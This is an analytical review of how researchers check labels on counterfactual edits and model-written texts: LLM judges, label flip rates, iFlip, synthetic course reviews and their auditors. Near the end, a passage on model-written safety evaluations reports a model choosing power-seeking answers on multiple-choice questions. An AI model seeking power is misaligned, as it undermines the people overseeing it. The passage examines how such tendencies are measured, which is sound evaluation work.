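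Generating many rewrites can make this worse. Suppose ten rewrites of a comment pass the cut-offs, each has an independent 10% chance of containing a reference that the classifier missed, and rewrites with a missed reference always rank above those without one. The top rewrite would then be faulty 65% of the time, compared with 10% for a rewrite picked at random. Real rankings are less extreme, but generating more rewrites still makes it more likely that a faulty one ranks first.

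Raters can reject the top rewrite, but they can't tell that the fourth on the list was fine. A simple remedy would be to show them the next rewrite whenever they reject one, which adds reading only for the comments that failed. Rewrites could also be ranked by the classifier's confidence that the reference is gone, with only a minimum similarity required. Fryer and colleagues leave better automatic selection to future work, so nobody knows how many of the 105 either change would recover.

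The 75% is a rough figure. The 105 rewrites only had to look plausible to one person, while the other 187 had to meet four criteria by majority vote. If half of the 105 had failed a full rating, overall success would have been about 62%. The 75% also leaves out the 13 comments for which no rewrite got through the filters. Including them lowers it to 73%.

### What a stricter similarity cut-off would do

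Higher similarity cut-offs don't necessarily select better rewrites. In the example above, a BLEU cut-off of 0.7 would reject every rewrite that removed the reference and keep the one that didn't. Even the actual cut-off of 0.5 rejects "How would you feel about opening a meeting?", which is close enough in meaning to pass under the instructions.

A strict cut-off would also skew the test set. It would mostly reject rewrites of comments with several related references, such as one in the study that mentions Muslims, the Muslim Brotherhood, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, all of which LaMDA had to replace. The remaining comments would have a single, obvious mention, which word lists already handle well. Of the Islam comments where deleting keywords worked, substitution succeeded on 98.5% and LaMDA on 75%.

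Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, studied the same tension in rewriting tasks such as making a text more polite or more positive. For each source sentence, they made one rewrite that changed the style substantially but kept the content, and another that stayed closer to the original wording but contained an error. In one rewrite with an error, "President of China lunches with Brazilian President" became a cheerful headline about lunch with the Brazilian first lady. Three workers rated how well each of the 500 rewrites preserved the content. The correlation with their ratings was −0.17 for BLEU, 0.11 for BERTScore and 0.82 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that was given the intended style change.

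Pauli and colleagues built the set to expose this weakness, so these correlations are weak evidence of how similarity scores perform on ordinary output. On rewrites from existing systems, BERTScore had an average correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, slightly higher than Llama's 0.64. A developer who validated BERTScore on such data would not have seen the weakness. Fryer and colleagues' ranking is harder for BERTScore because the program compares many attempts at the same edit, and the attempts that change too little rank highest.

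### Who rated the rewrites, and which comments they saw

The three raters were authors of the paper. They didn't know which method had produced each text, but they could often have guessed, because in the printed examples the word-list methods put everything in lower case and LaMDA doesn't. They practised on two smaller batches and discussed their disagreements, which probably made them agree more without making them representative of other readers. Fryer and colleagues note that all three were white citizens of Western countries, which may have affected what they saw as a neutral substitute. The paper gives no agreement figures.

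The restriction to non-toxic comments was sensible, since some comments in CivilComments are toxic only because they contain a slur, and removing the slur removes the toxicity. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) had already explained that a comment may also be toxic only because it attacks or stereotypes a vulnerable group, so a fair classifier need not give the same score after the group changes. Because of the restriction, the 96.3% can't be assumed to hold for abusive comments, where testers would look for abuse that a classifier misses.

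Tests written from scratch avoid some of this difficulty because their writers control what makes a sentence hateful. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that HateCheck, a set of 3,728 human-validated test cases, has 325 hateful templates that keep the same label for all seven groups it covers. However, template sentences are less varied than real comments.

### What the accepted rewrites showed

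Fryer and colleagues used the accepted rewrites to test Perspective API, which Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe as the de facto standard for automatic toxicity measurement in research. Removing the reference to Islam lowered the toxicity score by an average of 0.15 with LaMDA's rewrites, 0.17 with deletion and 0.08 with substitution. Substitution had the highest pass rate but showed the smallest effect, so a high pass rate is a poor guide to how much a set of rewrites can reveal. The researchers suspect that the classifier treats any mention of religion as somewhat toxic. If so, swapping Islam for Christianity would hide part of the problem.

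Some of the drop could come from the rewording itself. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that changing the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed a language model's answer in 14.9% of cases, while paraphrasing one sentence changed it in 14.1%. Fryer and colleagues had no such comparison. Random effects of rewording should raise some toxicity scores and lower others, so they can't easily explain a consistent drop. But LaMDA's developers had trained it to avoid toxic language, so its rewrites may be milder in general. The result for deletion, which rewords nothing, suggests that rewording isn't the main cause. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes on December 31, 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat this part of the study.

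### Later ways of selecting edits

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) replaced the ranking with a loop in which one language model edits a CivilComments text to remove a surface feature, often a word for a demographic group. A fixed rule checks that the feature is gone, and a second model checks that the rest is intact. If the edit fails, the first model tries again, using the reasons for the failure and a list of its earlier attempts. One reviewer audited 100 accepted edits, half of them comments and half inference pairs. The feature was gone in 98 of the edits, and the label still held for 49 of the 50 comments.

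These figures are much better than LaMDA's 44% to 71% for removed references, but the task was easier. A rule that looks for "Muslim" passes a rewrite once the word is gone, even if "hijab" is still there. Fryer and colleagues' raters would have rejected that rewrite. With 50 comments, the true rate of preserved labels could be as low as about 89%. Since the reviewer read only accepted edits, the audit doesn't measure how many good edits the second model rejected.

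*Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) relied on people much earlier in the process. Its collection contains 98,583 text pairs that differ in the gender, race or age of the people mentioned. A program first searched for suitable passages, and it was allowed to return many unsuitable ones because human annotators would inspect the passages later and could discard those. This requires more reading than Fryer and colleagues' pipeline, but the annotators see most of the program's mistakes and can correct them.

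## Using a model to check whether the label has changed

Fryer and colleagues wanted edits that left the toxicity label unchanged. Developers who make extra training data often want small edits that do change the correct label, so that a classifier learns from two nearly identical texts with different labels. If an edit doesn't change the correct label, the new label is wrong, and the classifier learns a difference that isn't there.

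The label flip rate is the share of edited texts whose correct label differs from the original's. Measuring it directly means having people label every edited text, so most developers ask a judge model instead. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, define the rate in terms of the correct label but calculate it from the judge's answers:

$$\text{LFR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(y'_k\neq y_k)$$

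Here $N$ is the number of edited texts, $y_k$ is the correct label of the $k$-th original, $y'_k$ is the judge's label for the edited version, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 otherwise.

This rate falls when the judge misses a real label change and rises when it misclassifies a text whose label is still the same, even if the text was never edited. One judge in the study, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 79% on ordinary articles from AG News, a dataset of news stories on four topics, so it would report a label flip rate of about 20% for unedited articles.

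The formula also counts any change of label as a success, even if the new label isn't the intended one. If a program tries to turn a sports report into business news but produces a story about world politics, the result counts as a flip, yet a developer who labels the text "business" has mislabeled it.

### A changed prediction or a changed label

Researchers also use counterfactuals to explain classifiers. For that purpose, they look for a small edit that changes the classifier's prediction, whether or not the prediction is right. An edit can therefore have four outcomes:

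| | Correct label changed | Correct label unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction changed | Useful for explanation and for training | Useful for explanation, but the new label would be wrong |
| Prediction unchanged | Useful for training, and the classifier missed the change | The edit failed |

TextFooler and similar programs search for cases in which the classifier changes its answer but shouldn't. A developer who measures success by the classifier's predictions will count those cases as valid counterfactuals.

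### Seven judges for each generator

Wang and colleagues wanted to know which models make good judges of edits meant for training. They had five language models (three sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of Llama 3) edit texts from AG News, SST2 and SNLI, using two prompting methods. FIZLE has the model pick out the important words before it edits, and FLARE has it identify underlying features, then the words linked to them. There were 15 judges in total, and seven of them labelled each generator's edits. The researchers sorted the judges by their relationship to the generator:

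| Relationship | Judges for edits by Qwen2.5-7B | Times closest to people ÷ times furthest |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Qwen2.5-7B | not given |
| Same family | Qwen2.5-72B | not given |
| Distilled: same design and size, trained on a stronger model's output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.83 |
| Independent, fine-tuned on the dataset | BERT, RoBERTa | 0.54 |
| Independent, not fine-tuned | Phi4-14B, Mistral-Large | 2.17 |

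For the comparison with people, 90 native English speakers labelled 15 edited texts each. The sample had 45 texts for each of the 30 combinations of generator, dataset and method. Independent judges without fine-tuning came closest to the human flip rate most often. The best judge was still off by 22.78 points on average, and the researchers conclude that people still need to be involved.

The advice to use an independent judge makes sense, because a model that wrote a faulty edit may repeat its mistake when judging it. Models can also favour their own work for other reasons. Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, found that GPT-4 preferred its own edits. They suspected that its safety training was the cause, since those edits contained no harmful content.

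The evidence for the advice in *Truth or Twist?* is thin, however. The published ratios are consistent with an independent judge without fine-tuning being closest in 13 of 30 cases and furthest in 6. Two of the seven judges were always of this kind, so one of them would be closest about nine times by chance. Models also did not consistently favour their own edits. On SNLI with FIZLE, Qwen2.5-7B found fewer flips in its own edits than any other judge did, while Llama3-70B found more in its own.

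### What the differences can show

The differences in the study's main table must be the human rate minus the judge's rate, although Wang and colleagues describe the reverse. The human rate on SNLI is 100% and the differences there are positive, so under their description the judges would have found flips in more than 100% of the texts. An appendix confirms this with a human rate of 62.22% on SST2, a judge's rate of 85.80% and a printed difference of −23.58. The judges therefore found fewer flips than people did on SNLI and usually more on SST2.

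These are differences between overall rates, which can agree even when the individual labels don't. Suppose 60 of 100 edits really changed the label, and a judge correctly flags 48 of them but also flags 12 of the other 40. Its flip rate of 60% is correct, but 24 of its 100 verdicts are wrong.

A judge that ignored the texts and picked labels at random makes the problem clearer. With four topics to choose from, it would pick something other than the original label 75% of the time:

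| Dataset | Average human flip rate | Range of judges' flip rates | Expected from random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.9% | about 20–80% | 75% |
| SST2 | 58.2% | about 60–90% | 50% |
| SNLI | 100% | about 40–85% | 67% |

Over the 30 sets, the random judge's expected rate would differ from the human rate by about 17 points on average, less than the best real judge's 22.78 points.

Mistral-Large's results are similarly hard to interpret. On FLARE edits, it was the closest judge to the human rate on SST2 for four of the five generators and the furthest on SNLI for all five. It reported relatively few flips on both datasets, which put it closer to the human rate where that rate was low and further away where it was 100%. It scored 84% on ordinary sentiment classification, while most of the other judges scored above 90%. Wang and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the ordinary task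 doesn't make a model a good judge. That may be true, but in this comparison a judge could get closer to the human rate on SST2 by missing more flips.

The sample size adds uncertainty. With 45 texts, a human rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 13 points. The judges' rates come from the much larger full sets. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on only the 45 texts, but more than two dozen of the rates they print for this check are identical to the full-set rates. Some of these, such as 60.20%, are impossible with 45 texts.

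### Can every edit have worked?

The human rate on SNLI was 100% in all ten sets, so people's labels differed from the original for all 450 texts. On AG News, the same generators' rates ranged from 62% to 87%. If each edit had a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all 450 would succeed is about 1%. Readers also make mistakes, and some of their mistakes should have matched the original label by accident.

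Wang and colleagues suggest that inserted keywords swayed the participants, while the judges reasoned more carefully. Their example is a baseball report in which the pitcher Randy Johnson now strikes out 14 "deals" and his team ends a losing streak in the stock market. They write that people might recognise Johnson and disregard the business words, or might fall for the business words. This could account for a high flip rate or a low one, but hardly for exactly 100% ten times. (The example also shows that some edited texts have no clear correct label. The article is now nonsense about both baseball and finance.)

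The labelling procedure leaves other possibilities open:

- The instructions told participants that the study was about how people simulate a model's behaviour. They described the texts as "explanations" and asked for the most appropriate label based on these alone. Some participants may have given the label they expected from a model instead of their own.
- Agreement between participants was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55. If they used the labels about equally often, two readers disagreed on roughly 22% to 34% of the texts, depending on the dataset. Where no majority emerged, the researchers chose the label themselves.
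- The study reports at least two readers per text, but 90 people reading 15 texts each provide 1,350 readings, and the 30 sets contain 1,350 texts. Either some people read more than 15, or many texts had only one reader.

A training experiment gives another reason to doubt the human labels. The researchers trained BERT classifiers on 500 original texts and their edited versions, using each judge's labels in turn. The classifiers scored 77% to 88% on ordinary news and 78% to 88% on ordinary film reviews. On the edited texts with human labels, they scored 24% to 30% on news and 52% to 60% on reviews, where guessing would score 25% and 50%. A classifier that always predicted the original topic would also score about 27% on the edited news, so that result may only mean that the edits were incomplete. The result for reviews is harder to explain, since most judges were over 90% accurate on ordinary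 reviews and judged the large majority of edits successful.

One possible cause is an error in matching the participants' answers to the texts. On SNLI, comparing labels stored in two different formats would make every text look flipped. This is speculation, but a recount from the original answers would settle it. Until then, the 22.78-point gap can't all be attributed to the judges' error, because some of it may come from the human labels.

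The same experiment weakens the claim that judges closer to people provide better training labels. On AG News, the most accurate classifier for every generator used labels from BERT or RoBERTa. For four of the five generators, one of those two judges was the furthest from the human rate. Every judge's labels improved accuracy on ordinary news, but some of the improvement may come from having twice as much training data, because the comparison classifiers had only the 500 originals.

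### Six copies of one model

When the label is the answer to a question, there are too many possible answers for a random guess to be right, so agreement between a model and the intended answer should be stronger evidence that the label is correct. Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021), in *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, tested a filter based on this idea. For a question such as who captains the Richmond Football Club, their program finds other passages with related answers and writes a new question for each, perhaps about the captain of the club's reserve team. An example is sound if the passage answers the new question and the recorded answer is correct.

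The filter consists of six reading models with the same design and training data, which differ only in their random starting points and the order of the training examples. An example stays if at least five of them agree on the answer. The researchers then checked examples by hand:

| Source of the passage | Wrong before filtering | Wrong after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Search for related passages | 29.8% | 25.3% |
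| Passage from the original example | 27.9% | 20.7% |
| Random Wikipedia passage | 30.7% | 28.3% |

In the main method (top row), a quarter of the examples were still wrong, although 96% of the questions in a separate check were fluent. The filter couldn't have done much better, because it discarded only about 5% of the examples. Even if every one of those had been wrong, about 26% of the rest would still have been wrong. (The published 25.3% is slightly lower, which rounding and sampling error can explain, since the check covered 300 examples.)

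The six models probably agree on many bad examples because they were all trained on Natural Questions. The program that writes the questions was also trained on it, so it may share their weaknesses. One faulty question asks "which theory states that all motion is a function of?" and has the answer "general relativity". The question is incomplete, but a reading model can still answer it by finding the name of a theory in the passage. Requiring all six models to agree would discard more examples, but probably not many in which they make the same mistake.

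Paranjape and colleagues sensibly treated training and test data differently. They trained on the filtered examples despite the errors, and accuracy on a set of biomedical questions rose from 35.9% to 42.9%. Adding examples from the other two sources, which had similar error rates, lowered accuracy. For test data, they read examples and removed the faulty ones until they had 1,000 pairs of each of two kinds. If a quarter were faulty, they would have had to read roughly 2,700 pairs.

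### Editing until the classifier changes its answer

Some newer programs put the classifier inside the editing process. iFlip, which Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, introduced, works as follows:

1. A language model edits a text to fit a target label.
2. A BERT classifier labels the result. If it gives the target label, the program stops and keeps the edit.
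3. If not, the language model tries again, up to five times. It gets feedback such as the classifier's confidence, the words that influenced the classifier most or its own written criticism of the last attempt.

The researchers measure validity by how often editing the text changes BERT's prediction. They measure closeness to the original by the similarity of sentence embeddings, and fluency by the text's perplexity under GPT-2. None of these scores uses the correct label. This definition of validity is reasonable for explaining BERT. With Llama 3.3 70B as the editor, iFlip changed BERT's prediction for over 99% of film reviews.

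Other 2026 work measures success similarly. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) both count changed predictions. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), on reviews that judge several features of a product, combines predicted sentiment with a fluency score or perplexity. Its researchers added a later check by an outside evaluator for edits that pass this filter but contradict themselves, such as by calling the same feature "poor and smooth".

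Retrying until BERT's prediction changes gives BERT more chances to misclassify an edit, and the program keeps the misclassified edits. Wang, Wang and Feldhus tested for something like this by running a RoBERTa classifier on edits made for BERT. With a small editing model and confidence feedback, the edits changed BERT's prediction for 78.4% of AG News articles and RoBERTa's for 55.2%. Both classifiers are about 95% accurate on ordinary articles, so both should usually detect a real change of topic. At least 23 of every 100 edits changed BERT's prediction but not RoBERTa's, and many of these probably didn't change the topic. The gap was smaller with Llama 3.3 70B as the editor (89.0% against 80.4%), perhaps because a better editor more often changes the topic.

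The distinction matters once developers use the edits as training data, as Wang, Wang and Feldhus also did. They compared edits by the small editing model with edits written by people. The figures below are accuracies on the ordinary test sets, with a range for iFlip's different kinds of feedback:

| Edits added to the training data | IMDb reviews | SNLI, first statement edited | SNLI, second statement edited |
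|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 40.9% | 40.9% |
| iFlip | 87.9–93.1% | 37.4–40.4% | 37.5–44.1% |
| Written by people | 92.7% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

For film reviews, the program's edits were about as useful as people's. For inference, they helped little and often did some harm, while human edits to the second statement raised accuracy by more than 17 points. Wrong labels are a likely reason, because an edit that makes BERT classify a review as negative has usually made the review negative, while BERT's answers on inference are easier to change without changing how the two statements are logically related. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, and the human edits may have been better in other ways.

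The user study can't settle this either, because its three participants were not asked for the correct label. They rated ten AG News examples on how well the edits explained BERT's decision and how satisfying and practical the edits were.

### Newer judges

All the judges in *Truth or Twist?* were open models released by early 2025, and developers now have much stronger models. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet to judge each rewrite and five automatic checks for simpler matters, such as whether any word for a profession remains and whether the length is still similar.

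A model can be independent of the generator and still judge poorly. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Mistral-7B wrote pairs of replies, one meant to satisfy a given criterion and the other to violate it, and the researchers inspected the pairs by hand. Qwen2.5-7B, a judge from a different model family, changed its verdict in the intended direction for only 37.7% of 493 pairs. It gave both replies the same verdict in 39.6% of pairs and reversed the intended verdicts in 17.8%.

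Larger judges have done better. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) used a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters as the judge in a test based on edited images. The model's verdicts matched one person's in 86 of 100 cases and another's in 99 of 112, while the two people agreed in 88 of 100. This result may not carry over to text, because changes in an image may be easier to see than changes in what a sentence implies.

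For inference, Ravuru and Srivastava compared six possible judges with human labels from ChaosNLI, where 100 people labelled each item. They report accuracies of 66.7% to 81.6%. They chose Qwen3-32B, which scored 80.3%, partly because it came from a different family than their generator, GPT-4o. They asked each judge about the three possible labels in turn, and the right answer was "no" for two of them, so a judge that rejected every label would score 66.7%, the same as Llama 3.3 70B.

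As a judge, Qwen3-32B accepted 72.7% of correct labels and rejected 84.1% of wrong ones. At those rates, if 80% of a generator's edits had the right label, about 95% of the edits the judge accepted would be correctly labelled. If only half did, the figure would be 82%. The same judge can therefore be good enough for one generator but not for another, and in both cases it would reject more than a quarter of the correctly labelled edits. ChaosNLI consists of items on which people disagree, so a judge should do better on ordinary text. In Ravuru and Srivastava's audit of accepted edits, the label still held for 45 of the 50 inference pairs. The other five were borderline; in one, for example, "never" had become "rarely".

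Asking an LLM judge twice can help find doubtful cases. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), judges labelled items from SNLI and MNLI, then saw the same items presented differently. They changed 1,127 answers on SNLI and 1,524 on MNLI, and slightly more than half of these had been wrong the first time. Switching to the second answer would not have helped, because it would have corrected about 1,220 mistakes and introduced 1,250 new ones. But answers that changed were much more likely than average to be wrong, so a team could send those texts to human reviewers first.

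## Texts written by a model to fit an assigned label

Most of the texts discussed so far are edited versions of texts with known labels. Developers also choose a label first, have a language model write a new text to fit it, and record that label as correct. A similarity score can't check such a text because there is no original to compare it with. A model asked for an unfavourable review might write "I expected to hate the movie, but I didn't", which is fluent and on topic but has the wrong label. Many of the texts that GPT-3 generated as contradictions for WANLI also had the wrong label.

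### Course reviews written to order

Universities rarely release student feedback, and labelling it is expensive. Aperstein and Apartsin (2026), in *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, therefore generated 10,000 course reviews for training classifiers. The classifiers have to find which aspects of a course a student comments on, such as workload or exam fairness, and whether each comment is positive, neutral or negative. Each review came about in three steps:

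1. A program drew one, two or three aspects from a list of 20, and a sentiment for each. These became the label.
2. It separately drew 15 details about the course, the student and the writing style, such as the student's reason for taking the course.
3. It put both into a prompt, and GPT-5-nano wrote the review.

To make the reviews sound as if real students wrote them, the prompt told the model to concentrate on one or two memorable things and not to cover every aspect. If the label lists three aspects and the model follows this instruction, it may well leave one out, but the label will still list it.

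The details drawn in the second step can also contradict the label. In one printed example, the label is "interest: positive, accessibility: negative", but one of the details is that the course suited the student's schedule more than their interests. In the resulting review, the student explains that they took the course for the schedule, "not because OS was my thing" (OS is operating systems), which few readers would take as a positive comment about interest. The review also opens with a complaint about the course's software platform, which came from another detail. The complaint clearly belongs under "tooling usability", one of the 20 aspects, but that aspect is missing from the label. Several other details, such as the timing of feedback and the quality of support, also overlap with aspects on the list, so omissions like this are probably common.

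### What the auditors found

Aperstein and Apartsin had GPT-5.2 act as a strict auditor for 250 of the reviews. Given each review and its label, it judged whether the text supported each aspect and whether the sentiment matched. It found 386 of the 501 aspects (77%) in the text, but the sentiment matched the label for only 212 (42%). In 53 reviews (21%), the sentiment matched for every aspect. If the auditor counted sentiment matches only for aspects it found, the sentiment matched for 55% of those aspects, compared with about a third for random sentiments.

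The same auditor also checked three other samples, and two of them did much better:

| Reviews audited | Aspect found | Sentiment matched |
|---|---|---|
| 250 from the finished set | 77% | 42% |
| 25 from a pilot run | 77% | 32% |
| 30 written directly from the final prompt | 100% | 74% |
| 150 prompts run again later | 94% | 76% |

The gap between the first two rows and the last two is too large to be chance. Every review came from its own request, and the pilot run of 25 reviews had the same problem, which counts against the researchers' suggestion that labels drift when a model generates text at scale. Cut-off reviews don't explain the gap either, since the 841 reviews that hit the length limit had about the same audit scores as the others. The runs may have used different settings, such as how much the model reasons before it writes. Until somebody finds the cause, the 42% is a poor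 guide to what GPT-5-nano can do beyond this set of reviews.

The 77% may be too high. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.2 read 1,000 of the reviews without their labels and listed the aspects and sentiments itself. It found only 31% of the labelled aspects, though it confirmed most labelled aspects when it was shown them. Judging by its published scores, it listed about three aspects per review, one more than the average label does, and only about a fifth of these were in the label. Some of the aspects it confirmed were probably faint hints that a reader without the label would overlook, and a classifier also has to work without the label.

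The researchers audited all 10,000 reviews with GPT-4.1-mini because it was cheaper than GPT-5.2. On the 250 reviews, it agreed with GPT-5.2 on 87% of the aspects and 79% of the sentiments. Two other cheap auditors, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with GPT-5.2 on 72% and 68% of the sentiments. An auditor that rejected every sentiment would have agreed on 58%. The researchers conclude that the choice of auditor hardly matters, but these figures only weakly support that. Two larger open models did better, with kappas of 0.56 and 0.65 for sentiment.

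The auditors also differed in strictness. GPT-4.1-mini gave a perfect score to 37.5% of all the reviews, whereas GPT-5.2 had given one to 21% of its sample. At these rates, more than two-fifths of the reviews with a perfect score from GPT-4.1-mini would not get one from GPT-5.2, even if every review that GPT-5.2 scored as perfect also got a perfect score from GPT-4.1-mini.

### The audit score as a filter

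Each review's audit score was the share of its aspects that had the right sentiment according to GPT-4.1-mini. Aperstein and Apartsin trained BERT classifiers on different parts of the set and tested them on 2,829 real student comments that people had labelled. The sentiment error below is the average squared difference between the predicted and the human sentiment, where negative is −1, neutral 0 and positive 1:

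| Training reviews | Number | Average audit score | Sentiment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best quarter | 2,500 | 1.00 | 0.389 |
| Best half | 5,000 | 0.91 | 0.356 |
| Random half | 5,000 | 0.59 | 0.411 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.58 | 0.351 |
| Worst quarter | 2,500 | 0.04 | 0.710 |

The highest-scoring half of the reviews produced better classifiers than a random half in seven of eight repetitions, so the score contains useful information about the labels. In a stricter comparison, the researchers matched 3,441 high-scoring reviews with low-scoring ones that had the same aspects, mix of sentiments, length and formality, and the high-scoring reviews again gave a lower error (0.412 against 0.519).

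But the best half was no better than the full set. The extra 5,000 reviews made up for their worse labels, so a developer who already had all 10,000 would have gained only a shorter training run by discarding half. Filtering also made no difference to how well the classifiers found the aspects. It would have been more useful to compare 10,000 filtered reviews with 10,000 unfiltered ones. Writing the whole set cost about $0.44 and auditing it about $1.70, so the researchers could have generated twice as many reviews and kept the better half for under $5.

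The worst quarter was very poor training data. The classifier trained on it had an error of 0.710 in the table, which covers only the aspects that the classifier detected. By the published label counts, giving every aspect the same mildly positive sentiment would have produced a lower error, about 0.61. The paper nevertheless states that discarding the worst quarter is the wrong move. Its results suggest the opposite, and the sentence may have been meant to warn against training on that quarter. Nobody trained a classifier on the other three quarters, which would have tested the advice directly.

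Changing how the program drew the labels helped as well. Real students who like a course tend to praise most of it, but the program drew each sentiment independently. As a result, only 22% of the synthetic reviews that covered several aspects had the same sentiment for all of them, compared with 50% to 72% in three sets of real reviews. When the researchers drew an overall mood first and made the sentiments depend on it, the error on the same student comments fell from 0.566 to 0.409. They calculated these errors slightly differently from those in the table, so the two sets aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is large for a change that needs no auditor and discards no reviews.

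The audit score is coarse for triage. A review has at most three aspects, so only five scores are possible, and 2,220 reviews tie at zero. A team with time to read 2,000 would fill its whole queue from that group, with no way to choose among them.

### Did people agree with the auditor?

In the first of two checks against human judgment, the researchers took real comments with human labels and made faulty versions of the labels by reversing a sentiment or adding an aspect that wasn't there. The auditor, GPT-4.1-mini, accepted 69% of the correct labels and rejected 89% of the reversed sentiments and 87% of the added aspects. If 42% of the labels in the synthetic set are right, these rates imply that roughly 81% of the labels it accepts would be correct, and that it would reject nearly a third of the correct ones. The share of accepted labels that are correct is probably lower, because a reversed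 sentiment is easier to notice than one that the text merely understates. The auditor also missed more of the added aspects when a comment already covered several, rejecting 90% of them in comments with one aspect but 74% in comments with three or more.

Second, three people read 300 of the synthetic reviews. For each labelled aspect, they judged whether the review mentioned it and with what sentiment, without seeing the assigned sentiment. A majority found 70% of the aspects. The rate rose with the audit score:

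| Audit score group | Average score | Aspects that people found |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.10 | 55% |
| Second quarter | 0.42 | 71% |
| Third quarter | 0.73 | 75% |
| Highest quarter | 1.00 | 79% |

The trend is real but weak. Even in the highest group, where the auditor had approved every sentiment, people couldn't find a fifth of the aspects. Treating the four groups as a ranking gives an AUC of about 0.61 for detecting missing aspects. The score should be better at detecting wrong sentiments, since that is what it measures, but the paper doesn't break those results down by group.

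The 70% may be too high for the same reason as the auditor's 77%. Readers saw only aspects that came from the label, so anyone who tended to answer "yes" would have looked accurate. Mixing in aspects from other reviews would have shown how often readers answered "yes" to aspects the model had not been asked to write about.

People agreed with the assigned sentiment only 38% of the time. Aperstein and Apartsin describe the auditor's 42% as a lower bound because the auditor was strict, but the people were no more lenient. It is unclear from the paper whether the 38% is a share of all the aspects or only of those that people found. The published margin of error (34% to 43%) fits the smaller group somewhat better, and in that case the sentiments matched barely more often than random ones would. The sentiments can't be entirely random, though, because classifiers trained on them learned something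 about sentiment in real comments. The three readers also had only moderate agreement on sentiment (multi-rater kappa of 0.49), so some of the mismatches come from reviews that people read differently.

### Labels inherited from a source text

Some developers take the label from an existing text instead of drawing it at random. Li, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Generation of Behavioral Test Cases For Natural Language Processing Using Clustering and Prompting*, gave Llama 2 customer reviews from Amazon and had it write several one-sentence reviews based on each. The simplest way to label the new sentences is to copy the source's label, but this fails when the source has mixed opinions. For example, a review that says a toy is well made but too expensive may be labeled "negative", and copying that label would mislabel a sentence written from it such as "The quality of the toy is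 pretty good!"

The example in the prompt can cause errors too. The researchers found that showing Llama 2 a negative example could make its sentences about a positive review more negative, so they always used an example with the same label as the source.

Li and colleagues had Llama 2 label the new sentences, then checked the labels by hand. They found and removed ten mislabeled sentences, most of which mixed praise and criticism. They don't say how many sentences they checked, but each run produced about 200. If the ten came from one run, they made up about 5% of it. BERT's error rate on these small test sets was between 1% and 6%, so ten wrong labels, if left in, could have accounted for most of its apparent mistakes.

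Removing the unclear sentences makes the remaining labels more reliable, but the test no longer measures how a classifier handles mixed opinions, which are common in real reviews. The researchers also had Llama 2 paraphrase each sentence five times and assumed that the label stayed the same. This increased one set from 558 sentences to 3,304. Any wrong label that the manual check missed could appear up to six times.

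### Questions with an answer key

Tests of a language model's own behaviour can have the same problem. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) used language models to write multiple-choice questions meant to reveal tendencies such as seeking power. The label is the answer key, which records the choice that shows the tendency. Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, teaches the method as four steps: describe the behaviour, have a model write examples, filter them with automatic checks and human review, and run the test.

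*Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking* examined one of the resulting collections, which has 24,500 questions in 16 categories. People wrote roughly a third of the questions. For the rest, a language model wrote each question, a model decided in a separate request which answer showed the behaviour, and crowd workers checked a sample.

Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones, although both sets are meant to measure the same things. Averaged over all categories, the gap was 23 percentage points for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5.

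The critique found wrong answer keys in the collection, but these errors can't easily explain the largest gap. If Haiku's true rate were 25% on both sets, reversing every key in one set would raise its measured rate only to 75%. The subjects of the questions probably mattered more. When the critique's researchers had a newer model write replacements, the gap shrank to two or three points, but only after they told the model to cover the same topics as the human-written questions. Two questions can both have correct keys and clearly be about power, yet measure different things.

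An automatic quality score did not reveal this. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini grade every question from 1 to 10 for relevance, a correct key and other properties. The model-written questions averaged 8.1 and the human-written ones 7.2. This doesn't prove the grades wrong, because the human-written questions had faults of their own and nobody knows Haiku's true tendency. For their replacement questions, the researchers discarded everything below 7, and the average rose from 8.1 to 8.5. Discarding low scores was bound to raise the average, so the increase doesn't show whether the discarded questions were worse. The researchers saved the discarded questions so that they could check some later.

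A more direct way to check the answer key is to tell a model to give the most power-seeking answer it can, then the least. If its answers don't match the key, the question may be unclear or the key may be wrong. When the researchers looked at the questions that failed this test, they often found them confusing or mislabelled. Other questions failed because the model refused to answer, so a person still has to read the failures.

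### Small checks and easy questions

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo recreate two reading tests that people had written, one about negation and one about quantities. GPT-4 Turbo wrote eight questions for each passage. The researchers then prompted a model to check the questions against the rules, and their program kept the first one that passed. After each major change to the prompt, one researcher read 16 questions. When the results stopped improving, the same researcher read 100 or more.

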